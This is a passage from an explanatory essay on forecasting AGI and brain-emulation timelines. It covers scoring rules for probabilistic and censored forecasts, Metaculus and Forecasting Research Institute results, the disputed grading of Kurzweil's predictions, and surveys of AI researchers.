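| Schons, optimistic | Mouse; human | Mid-2030s; late 2040s | Seeks more funding for the field |
| Schons, conservative | Mouse; human | Mid-2040s to mid-2050s; late 2060s to late 2090s | The same |
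| Sandberg, 2014 | Human | Median 2064, if it ever arrives | Academic; an Eon adviser by 2026 |

Eon's date for a mouse emulation comes from AIChief's *It's a digital fly, but not what you think*, a rewrite of a report by The Verge. Eon is very unlikely to meet that date. The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers about 0.2% of it, and a US government programme that began in 2023 aims to scan only a thirtieth of the brain by 2028. If Eon announces a mouse emulation by then, most of its connections will almost certainly be guesses.

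Zanichelli and colleagues think emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and larval fish, could arrive within the decade. One of them, Philip Shiu, owns shares in Eon, and Schons's company coordinated their report. Schons estimates that a well-tested insect model would take three to eight years and about $100 million. His budget includes $25 million for recording 50 animals, $50 million for mapping their brains and $10 million for the virtual body and related experiments. But it leaves blank the cost of any further experiments on how connections change and how chemical signals interact. His own requirements for a faithful emulation include both, so the project could cost much more and take much longer.

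His optimistic date for the mouse depends on inferring neural activity from brain structure, because he doesn't expect anyone to record a whole mouse brain by the 2030s. His optimistic date for the human is only about 13 years later, although a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons. He estimates that closing that gap would take about 20 years at the pace of Moore's law, but it would take 54 years at the rate the price of mapping a neuron has fallen. His conservative dates are easier to defend because they don't require every unproven step to work on schedule.

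Researchers can test the optimistic dates well before the mid-2030s. They are already mapping the brain of the zebrafish whose neural activity was recorded for ZAPBench. If adding the connectome to a model barely improves its predictions of that activity, inferring a mouse's activity from its wiring will look less feasible. If mapping a mouse neuron still costs hundreds of dollars in 2030, a whole mouse connectome will cost tens of billions, and Schons's optimistic date for the mouse will almost certainly be too early.

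## Scoring forecasts before and after the event

Most of the dates forecast for AGI and brain emulation are still in the future. The standard methods for scoring probabilities were developed largely for weather forecasts, which forecasters can check within days and repeat thousands of times. These methods need some adapting for an event that will happen at most once and hasn't happened yet.

### Calibration and the two main scores

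A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Being informative is a separate quality, which means giving high probabilities to some events and low ones to others. Someone who knows only that half of all questions resolve "yes" can answer 50% to every one and be calibrated, but the answers won't show which events are more likely. Accuracy, meaning how close the probabilities come to what happened, depends on both qualities.

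The two most common measures of accuracy are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. If p is the probability given to an event, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

Brier score = (p − o)²

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened).

Lower is better for both scores, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. The table applies them to three imaginary forecasters who answer the same 100 questions, half of which resolve "yes". The second and third forecasters give the correct answer a probability above 50% on 90 of the questions.

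| Forecaster's answers | Calibrated? | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | Yes | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| 90% or 10% | Yes | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| 99% or 1% | No, overconfident | 0.098 | 0.47 |

The overconfident forecaster is still far more accurate than the one who always answers 50%. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) describes the classic split of a Brier score into a calibration part and a refinement part. The refinement part is lower when a forecaster better separates events that happen from events that don't. The overconfident forecaster's calibration part is (0.99 − 0.90)² = 0.0081, and the refinement part is 0.09, the same as for the forecaster who answers 90% or 10%.

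Both scores reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance but reports some other probability q. The expected Brier score is

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²,

which is lowest when q is 0.7. The next table compares both scores with a simpler measure that many people would think of first, the plain distance between the probability and the outcome.

| Probability reported | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected distance |
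|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Under the distance measure, a forecaster who is 70% sure gets the best expected score by claiming certainty. Statisticians call a score "proper" if forecasters can't expect to improve it by misreporting their beliefs. The distance measure is therefore not proper, unlike the Brier and logarithmic scores.

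The choice between the two proper scores matters most for events that a forecaster considers very unlikely. If such an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% get nearly the same Brier score (0.98 and 1.00), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. The logarithmic score is probably better for AI timelines, because much of the disagreement is about how much probability to give to very early dates. However, a single wrong claim of certainty makes the logarithmic score infinite, as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out.

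Measuring calibration takes many forecasts. It takes about 84 independent events to distinguish a forecaster whose "70%" events happen 70% of the time from one whose "70%" events happen 60% of the time, with the usual margin of two standard errors. AGI will arrive once at most, so evaluators have to measure a forecaster's calibration on other questions, most of them short-range. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, research on forecasting has mostly stuck to short-range questions because nobody wants to wait fifty years for results.

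### Scoring a range of dates

Many forecasters give a range instead of a probability for each date. A range that should contain the answer half the time is easy to make safe by making it very wide, so a fair score has to charge for width. The interval score in Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, does this. For a central 50% range it is

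score = width / 4 + distance by which the range missed.

For a 50% range, each year by which the outcome misses the range adds the same penalty as four years of extra width. For a 90% range, it adds the same penalty as 20 years of extra width, because a miss should be much rarer.

Sandberg's middle 50% interval for the arrival of brain emulation, if it ever arrives, was 2053 to 2080. A bolder forecaster might say 2035 to 2050. If emulation arrives in 2045, Sandberg scores 27/4 + 8 = 14.75 and the bolder forecaster scores 3.75. If it arrives in 2070, Sandberg scores 6.75 and the bolder forecaster scores 23.75.

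### When the event hasn't happened

Suppose a forecaster gave a probability F that an event would happen by now, and it hasn't. The forecaster's probability for the actual outcome was 1 − F, so the logarithmic score is −ln(1 − F) and the Brier score is F². Taggart and his colleagues at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology show that this logarithmic score, combined with the usual one for events that have happened, still rewards honest forecasts. The combined score also works when the event might never happen, as in the one-fifth of Sandberg's scenarios where computers never become good enough.

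Take two people who forecast AGI, one giving a 40% chance of arrival by the end of 2026 and the other 5%. If 2026 ends without AGI, they gave that outcome 60% and 95%. The ratio between these, called the likelihood ratio, is

0.95 / 0.60 ≈ 1.6.

Someone who trusted the two forecasters equally beforehand should now give the slower one 61% of their trust and the faster one 39%. This shift is small, even though many people would say the faster forecast failed. If AGI had arrived, the ratio would have been 0.40 / 0.05 = 8 in favor of the faster forecaster. The next table continues the example with invented probabilities for later dates.

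| No AGI by the end of | Fast forecaster's probability of arrival | Slow forecaster's probability of arrival | Likelihood ratio | Trust in the slow forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 40% | 5% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 2028 | 60% | 8% | 2.3 | 70% |
| 2031 | 80% | 14% | 4.3 | 81% |
| 2036 | 95% | 25% | 15 | 94% |

The evidence builds up slowly, and only because the fast forecaster gave a high probability by a definite date. If two people gave AGI a 1% and a 0.1% chance of arriving before 2030, and it doesn't arrive, their forecasts will be almost impossible to tell apart, because the likelihood ratio is only 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.01. Yet one of them might expect AGI in 2040 and the other in 2140. An arrival before 2030 would count heavily against both forecasts, but the lack of one gives little support to either.

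The interval score has the same limitation. Taggart and colleagues adapt it by moving any date later than today back to today, in both the forecast and the outcome. Sandberg's range then shrinks to a single point and scores a perfect zero, as would any range that lies entirely in the future. Taggart and colleagues also prove that no score of this kind can work for forecasts of an average date. Two forecasters can agree on the probability of AGI by every date up to 2026 and still have very different averages, because one expects a longer wait if AGI hasn't arrived by then. Forecasters who want others to check their forecasts early should therefore publish medians and other percentiles.

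Scoring only the events that have already happened favours people who expect everything early. Taggart and colleagues showed this with 10,000 simulated products that eventually break. One forecaster had the best information and used it correctly. Another had the same information but systematically expected products to break too soon. When the researchers scored only the 21% of products that broke within four months, the biased forecaster scored better. A scorecard of AI forecasts that listed only the milestones AI has reached would also favour early forecasts, while one that listed only missed deadlines would favour late ones.

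Even with a valid score, a ranking can change as time passes. In the same simulation, a well-informed forecaster who always expected failures too late ranked above a less informed but unbiased one when scoring stopped at six months, but below when it stopped at twelve. A 2026 ranking of AI forecasters likewise covers only the part of their forecasts before 2027.

The scoring date should also not depend on the event. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, assume that whatever ends the observation tells us nothing more about when the event would have happened. A blogger who scores forecasts whenever AI has had a month of unusually fast progress breaks this assumption. Fixing the scoring dates in advance would avoid the problem.

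### What to score in the meantime

We can learn little about a forecast's accuracy from the fact that an event hasn't happened yet, so people usually score something else while they wait, such as the trends the forecast takes as inputs. Checking trends like the price of computing showed where Cotra's model went wrong. But accurate inputs don't guarantee the predicted outcome, as we saw with the supercomputer forecasts of the 1990s.

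Intermediate milestones are closer to what people care about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026 on the longest 80% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam later gave a figure of 4 hours for the same model, taken from METR's chart. If that figure is right, the median forecast was already too low.

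It's less clear what that near-immediate result means for the same panel's AGI forecasts. An expert could believe that AI will soon handle eight-hour programming tasks and also that most jobs won't be automated for decades. A missed milestone counts against a timeline only to the extent that the forecaster said beforehand how they were connected. Milestones also tend to be easy to measure, which probably favours AI, as it does with METR's tasks.

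The third substitute compares the observed pace with a predicted one. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario *AI 2027*. At that pace, an event placed 30 months into the scenario would happen 33 to 43 months in. This assumes that the ratio stays the same, which it may not. The later part of a fast scenario usually depends on AI speeding up its own development, and the early months provide little evidence about that.

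Scoring *AI 2027* this way is also a problem because, as Todd notes, it described what its authors considered the most likely course of events (the mode of their forecast), and their medians were later. Taggart and colleagues cite a proof that no score gives forecasters a reason to report their true mode. A fair evaluation would therefore score the probabilities the authors published and treat the scenario as an illustration.

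A pace comparison can also be circular. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project's original model used METR's time horizons to set how much effective compute an "Automated Coder" would need. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. If someone fits a model to METR's trend and METR's next measurement falls on it, that supports the trend but doesn't test the assumption that a particular time horizon amounts to an Automated Coder.

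### Many predictions, one test

A model that produces twenty predictions about AI may deserve credit for only one or two. Suppose a cautious forecaster gives each of ten benchmark milestones a 10% chance of being reached this year, a bolder one gives each 50%, and AI reaches all ten. If the milestones were independent, the likelihood ratio in favour of the bolder forecaster would be

(0.5 / 0.1)^10 ≈ 10 million.

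If all ten milestones depend on whether one underlying trend continues, they will all be met or all be missed. The ratio is then 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, the same as for a single milestone.

Real cases fall in between. If every pair of results has a correlation of r, the average of n results is about as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. Twenty results with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.9 independent results, and adding another eighty raises that only to 2.0.

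Skilled forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress in recent years. Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts see the misses since 2022 as "one big correlated failure" and expect forecasts to improve. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from historical base rates and adjusts a little, suits AI badly. The argument about correlated failures is strong for a batch of benchmarks in a single year but weaker across years, because forecasters in 2025 already knew about the surprises of 2023 and 2024 and could correct for them.

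### A question that stays open

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has asked since January 2020 when the first "weakly general" AI system will be publicly announced. An early wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, requires a single system to do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award;
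- score at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and after training on fewer than ten such exams;
- learn the 1980s Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

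The system must also be integrated enough to explain its exam answers, for example, so that a combination of four specialised programs does not qualify.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, claimed that AI had met every test but the Atari game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. But the question requires a single system to pass every test. Outsiders also can't easily check how many SAT exams were in a company's training data. In a Turing test, a judge can often expose a commercial chatbot by asking for something its developer has told it to refuse. Companies also have little to gain from teaching their best models to play an old Atari game.

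The question could stay open for years after most people would say the ability had arrived. It could also close suddenly, because a "confident credible statement" by the developers is enough to resolve it. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote. The official date is then the day the system's abilities first became public, which may be well before the vote.

The table shows the forecast from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) and from two later copies of the site.

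| Forecast as of | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | January 2026 | April 2027 | June 2030 |
| June 2026 | November 2026 | June 2028 | March 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2026 | September 2027 | November 2029 |

Between August 2025 and late July 2026, the median moved sixteen months later, to August 2028. Over much the same period, METR's estimate of the best model's time horizon rose from 214 minutes to at least 12 hours. Forecasters seem to have grown more pessimistic while AI improved.

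Most of that impression comes from the passage of time. Suppose someone accepted the August 2025 forecast and learned nothing afterwards except that no system had qualified by late July 2026. About 36% of the probability lay before that date and can be ruled out. Scaling the remaining 64% up to 100% moves the median to the date by which the old forecast gave a 68% chance, which is around the middle of 2029 if the probability is spread evenly between the published dates. The actual median was almost a year earlier, so forecasters had become more optimistic after accounting for the passage of time.

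By October the median had moved almost a year earlier again. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) points out that an aggregate can move just because different people are forecasting, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that individuals changed their minds. The October forecast also put a quarter of its probability before 23 September, which was already over a month in the past. Some forecasters may have thought that a qualifying system already existed and would be recognised later, and others may not have updated their answers.

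### Conditions and definitions

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave 2050 as its median year for AGI, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert thought that assumption was 80% likely. Multiplying by 0.8 removes the assumption, so the 50% chance of AGI by 2050 becomes 40%.

| AGI by | If it arrives before 2100 | Without that condition |
|---|---|---|
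| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional median is therefore in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because it combines the medians of two questions, and possibly no single expert holds both views.

The definition pushes the date later still. To count as AGI, a commercially available system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, so falling short in a single occupation is enough to delay the date. In October 2026, the Metaculus median for its own, differently defined "general AI" question was November 2030. The twenty-year gap between the two medians can't be read as a disagreement about how fast AI will improve until the same people have made forecasts under both definitions.

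The Forecasting Research Institute's question also resolves by opinion. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half the panel agrees that it exists, so each expert is forecasting what colleagues will say. This is a practical way to settle a vague question, but readers can easily misinterpret the answers. A 30% chance that most of a panel will choose an option is very different from a forecast that 30% of the panel will choose it. The institute corrected an error in an earlier report that arose from this kind of framing, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

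Conditions cause similar trouble in forecasts of uploading. In October 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave a 0.5% chance that mind uploading would come before AGI and a 4.5% chance that it would have happened by five years after AGI. The deadline in the second question depends on when AGI arrives, so neuroscientists and engineers would have until late 2035 if it arrives in November 2030, but until 2055 if it arrives in 2050. Two people with the same view of brain emulation could therefore give different answers because they expect AGI at different times. If AGI comes first, we will learn little about anyone's skill from the first question, since a forecaster who said 0.5% would beat one who said 5% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.05.

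## What the track records show

People have compared AI forecasts with outcomes for well over a decade, and the errors run in both directions. Many early researchers expected human-level AI decades too soon, but most forecasters of the early 2020s underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise. These findings are compatible because an AI can score well on tests without reaching human level. The results of these comparisons also depend heavily on which predictions the graders chose and how they scored them.

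### Dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, or the 50% date if the forecaster gave one. If a forecaster dated only a weaker or superhuman AI, he used that date without correcting it.

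The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala thought this was to be expected. Psychologists have found that experts perform best on repeated tasks with quick feedback, and someone forecasting the arrival of human-level AI has neither.

They also tested two popular theories about how people choose dates. The Maes-Garreau law holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. It fit the data poorly, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The other theory, that people always predict AI is 15 to 25 years away, fit better. Among the predictions they classed as expert, 21 of 62 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years in the future, compared with 13 of 33 (39%) among the non-expert ones. They concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AI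 will arrive.

That conclusion came from a spreadsheet error, according to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*. The public data has no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have used a column recording how each person arrived at a date, in which 62 entries read "expert authority". That label covers both experts who gave no reasons for their date and non-experts who relied on experts. Five people, including Kurzweil and Moravec, appear in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that the finding was a mistake.

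Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of work people did.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, but they are small. The percentages are consistent with 13 predictions by AGI researchers and only eight in the "others" group. The preference for dates about twenty years away also looks weaker, since 36% of all predictions now span a window of about fifteen years, compared with ten in the original data.

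Before this regrouping, AI Impacts had removed survey results, duplicates and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, which left 65 entries (*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*). Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AGI researchers may know more about their subject, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

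Even if forecasters strongly favored "twenty years away", that wouldn't prove they ignore the evidence. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always put the median date twenty years ahead. That is a reasonable belief for someone who has no idea how much work remains, but it gives other people very little reason to plan around the date.

### What the failed dates show

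By 2012, 15 of the 95 predicted dates had passed without human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala noticed that these failed predictions had placed human-level AI about as many years away as the full set did, and inferred that recent predictions probably shared their flaws. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this inference doesn't follow.

Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed: all three ten-year predictions, two twenty-year predictions and one thirty-year prediction. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of the total, because short predictions come due first. If the failures in a real data set have the same mix of short and long predictions as the whole set, the later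 predictions must have had a different mix from the earlier ones.

Comparing predictions from different periods directly works better. AI Impacts found that people making predictions before and after 2000 expected AI to be a similar number of years away, which gives some support to the original worry. The six predictions from before 1980 were more optimistic, and all of them put AI less than thirty years away. If they came from the same distribution as the rest, all six would be that short less than 2% of the time.

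Those six may not represent what researchers believed. In the early 1970s the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 researchers, and their median answer was fifty years. His form seems to have offered no option between twenty and fifty years, so the median is rough. It still implies a date in the early 2020s, which makes the typical respondent far less wrong than the people whose optimistic statements got into print.

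### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made many checkable predictions about life in 2009, 2019 and later years. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 and graded 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and three wrong. The first two groups make up 86% of the total, a figure that others often repeat, according to Luu's *futurist predictions*.

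*Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports a very different result. Armstrong divided the same material into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A separate group graded them too, through Youtopia, a website where people earned points for volunteering. He later organised 34 volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and they made 3,078 judgements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the totals.

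| Graders | Year graded | Statements | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil graded a further 12% of his predictions partly correct, and the volunteers couldn't decide on roughly a tenth of theirs.

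The gap between 86% and 42% has several possible reasons, and we can calculate the most that two of them could explain. First, Armstrong split the text into 172 statements, 25 more than Kurzweil did. If all 25 were false, Kurzweil's 127 successes would still be 74% of the total. Second, Kurzweil dated his predictions by decade and counted one as "essentially correct" if it was only a few years from coming true. Counting those 12 as false too leaves 115 out of 172, or 67%.

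The remaining gap of 25 percentage points must come mostly from disagreement about what the predictions meant and what the world was like. Kurzweil predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery, and he counts iPods worn as pins and phones in shirt pockets as examples. He also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counts cameras and music players as portable computers. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* also criticizes how loosely he defines his terms.

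The volunteers could be wrong too. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested they might not know which new products existed. Kurzweil gives one case where a critic was too hasty. In June 2009 nobody could buy a phone that translated speech, but by December translation apps were available for all the main kinds of smartphone.

None of these percentages measures skill by itself, because some predictions were much harder than others. Kurzweil predicted that drivers would use intelligent roads for long-distance travel, and also that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first prediction false and the second true, so Kurzweil scores 50% on the pair despite getting the harder one wrong. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance for claims this specific, but chance is a low standard. A better comparison would be with other people's predictions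 from 1999, graded by the same volunteers.

The lower score for 2019 is consistent with errors growing over time. Many of the failures were also closely related. All five statements that the volunteers unanimously rejected described virtual contact so realistic that people could mistake it for real contact or would even prefer it. These misses are closer to one mistake about virtual reality than to five independent mistakes.

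Kurzweil's defenders say he is usually right but about ten years early. Someone could test this by regrading the 2009 list against the facts of 2019, with the same volunteers and rules. Even if the defenders are right, a ten-year error is large for anyone relying on his forecast for 2029.

### The tournament of 2022

Later studies avoid most of these problems because the organisers fixed the questions beforehand and asked for probabilities. The 169 participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included experts on the risks and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by 2025.

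The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
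| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. If the four outcomes were independent, the likelihood ratio in favour of the experts would be

(21.4/9.3) × (25/7.2) × (43.5/20.1) × (8.6/2.3) ≈ 65.

The four questions weren't independent, because they all depended on the progress of large language models. If they count as a single piece of evidence, the ratio is the geometric mean of the four ratios, or about 2.8. That favours the experts, but not by enough to dismiss the superforecasters on other questions.

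Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Yet individual forecasters didn't beat either of two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the questions suited these rules, since many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

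### Two other sets of forecasts

In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid for a Metaculus tournament on AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covers 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023. Forecasters again underestimated benchmark scores, but they overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, so their forecasts showed no overall bias in either direction.

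Accuracy was poor. The forecasts averaged 0.7 on Metaculus's version of the logarithmic score, where higher is better and zero is the score for spreading the probability evenly over the whole range. The average for all such questions on the site was about 2.2. Forecasts that were too optimistic were usually far too optimistic. When the true value fell below the median forecast, it was below the 10th percentile more than half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for a calibrated forecast.

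Prieto had doubts about the computing questions because several were about the TOP500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations rather than AI. The number of new papers over six months may also depend more on conference deadlines than on progress. The benchmark result is therefore more relevant to AI than the results for computing and paper counts.

Forecasters were still underestimating AI progress on benchmarks in late 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports on a survey of its expert panel that closed on 20 December. The median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

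Models reached the 2030 figure almost at once, but the size of this apparent five-year error means little because the set had only 15 problems. The median forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, so the experts missed by three. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that each of the best earlier models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. The direction of the error fits the other studies.

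The forecasters seem to have adjusted. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030, although superforecasters had expected slower progress than experts in 2022. The panels don't contain the same people, so this is weak evidence about whether individual forecasters learned.

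### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts periodically asks researchers when they expect human-level AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports its 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. In the next survey, in December 2024, the date moved to 2042.

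Nobody can score these dates yet, but the revisions offer some evidence about their accuracy. Calibrated forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would already have made it. Two large revisions in the same direction suggest that researchers had been underestimating progress. This evidence is limited, because two revisions would go in the same direction half the time by chance, and each survey reached different people.

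The wording of the question affected the forecasts much more than any revision did. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for machines being able to fully automate every occupation was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so this date should be no later than the 2047 date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Anyone who scores the researchers in 2047 will have to decide which of the two answers they meant.

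### The grading of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and estimated that events in 2025 moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026 and later updated it to a range of 70% to 90%.

Kurzweil's scorecards are a reason to be careful when forecasters grade themselves. But this group reported that its scenario had predicted faster progress than occurred, which isn't what a group trying to claim success would say. The choice of measures matters more, because the scenario's numbers for 2025 were mostly about things that are easy to count, such as benchmark scores, computing power and revenue. An average dominated by these could look accurate even if the scenario's central claim, that AI will greatly speed up AI research, were turning out wrong.

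A rough outside check is possible using METR's time horizons. If the months-long tasks that the scenario expected by late 2026 mean at least one working month, the horizon had to grow from o3's two hours in April 2025 to 167 hours in November 2026. That is 6.4 doublings in 19 months, or 3.4 in the first ten months if growth was steady. METR's measurement of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 amounts to 2.6 doublings, so the pace was

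2.6 / 3.4 ≈ 76%.

This is close to the group's own grading, but the agreement is weak evidence because the wide interval for Opus 4.6 allows a pace anywhere from 39% to 150%. The scenario also has growth speeding up, so it requires fewer doublings in the early months than this calculation does.

### Why the errors changed direction

The early forecasts that failed were too optimistic about human-level AI, and the later ones were too pessimistic about test scores. Because these errors concern different things, they don't show that people have gone from expecting too much of AI to expecting too little. The same person could easily underestimate next year's benchmark scores and still expect AGI too soon. Nobody knows yet whether the AGI dates forecast in the 2020s are too early or too late.

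It is also doubtful that futurists in particular were too early. In AI Impacts' dataset, seven AI researchers who made predictions before 2000 had a median date of 1988, while eight futurists who did so had a median of 2031. The researchers' dates were earlier partly because most of them wrote earlier, but the predictions that had already failed came mainly from researchers.

Selection explains much of the early optimism. Bold predictions get more attention than cautious ones, and AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that this shifts published forecasts earlier by less than ten years. It compared public statements with surveys of similar people. In three of the seven comparisons, the survey's median was 7 to 23 years later, and in the other four it was about the same. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates a larger effect, roughly decades,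 from optimists choosing to work on AI. That estimate is based on the gap between the forecasts of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers, so it would be too high if the AGI researchers were better informed.

Selecting predictions by fame biases the sample even more. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers hoped that a small group could make a significant advance in one summer. People remember that hope because it was so wrong. Such cases are useful for studying how predictions go wrong, but not for estimating how often they do.

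Selection can't explain the later errors, because the tournaments chose their questions and participants before anyone knew the answers. Vague wording can't explain them either, because forecasters missed benchmark questions that were precise. Vagueness does explain why graders of Kurzweil's predictions disagree by more than 40 percentage points, but it doesn't make predicted dates systematically too early or too late.

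Relying on a single trend better explains the early failures. Moravec and Kurzweil were close on supercomputers but much too optimistic about what would follow. Forecasters went wrong when they used a trend in one quantity to date something else. Trends aren't always a bad guide, since extending them did at least as well as careful individual judgement in the 2022 tournament. Kurzweil's record is mixed in this respect too. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* found his software predictions much better than his hardware and biology predictions, whereas someone who understood only the hardware trend should have done best on hardware.

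General caution about technology doesn't explain the low AI forecasts either, because people in the 2022 tournament were far too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. So the problem was specific to AI. A likely cause is that the tournament's forecasts of training spending were also far too low, since models trained with more computation score higher on tests.

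Benchmark scores may also rise faster than the abilities people care about, because developers can aim at them. Prieto considered this as an explanation for why real-world indicators lagged behind test scores in the Metaculus results. He didn't put much weight on it, since most of the questions closed before or just after ChatGPT made AI a mass product.

### From benchmark records to AGI

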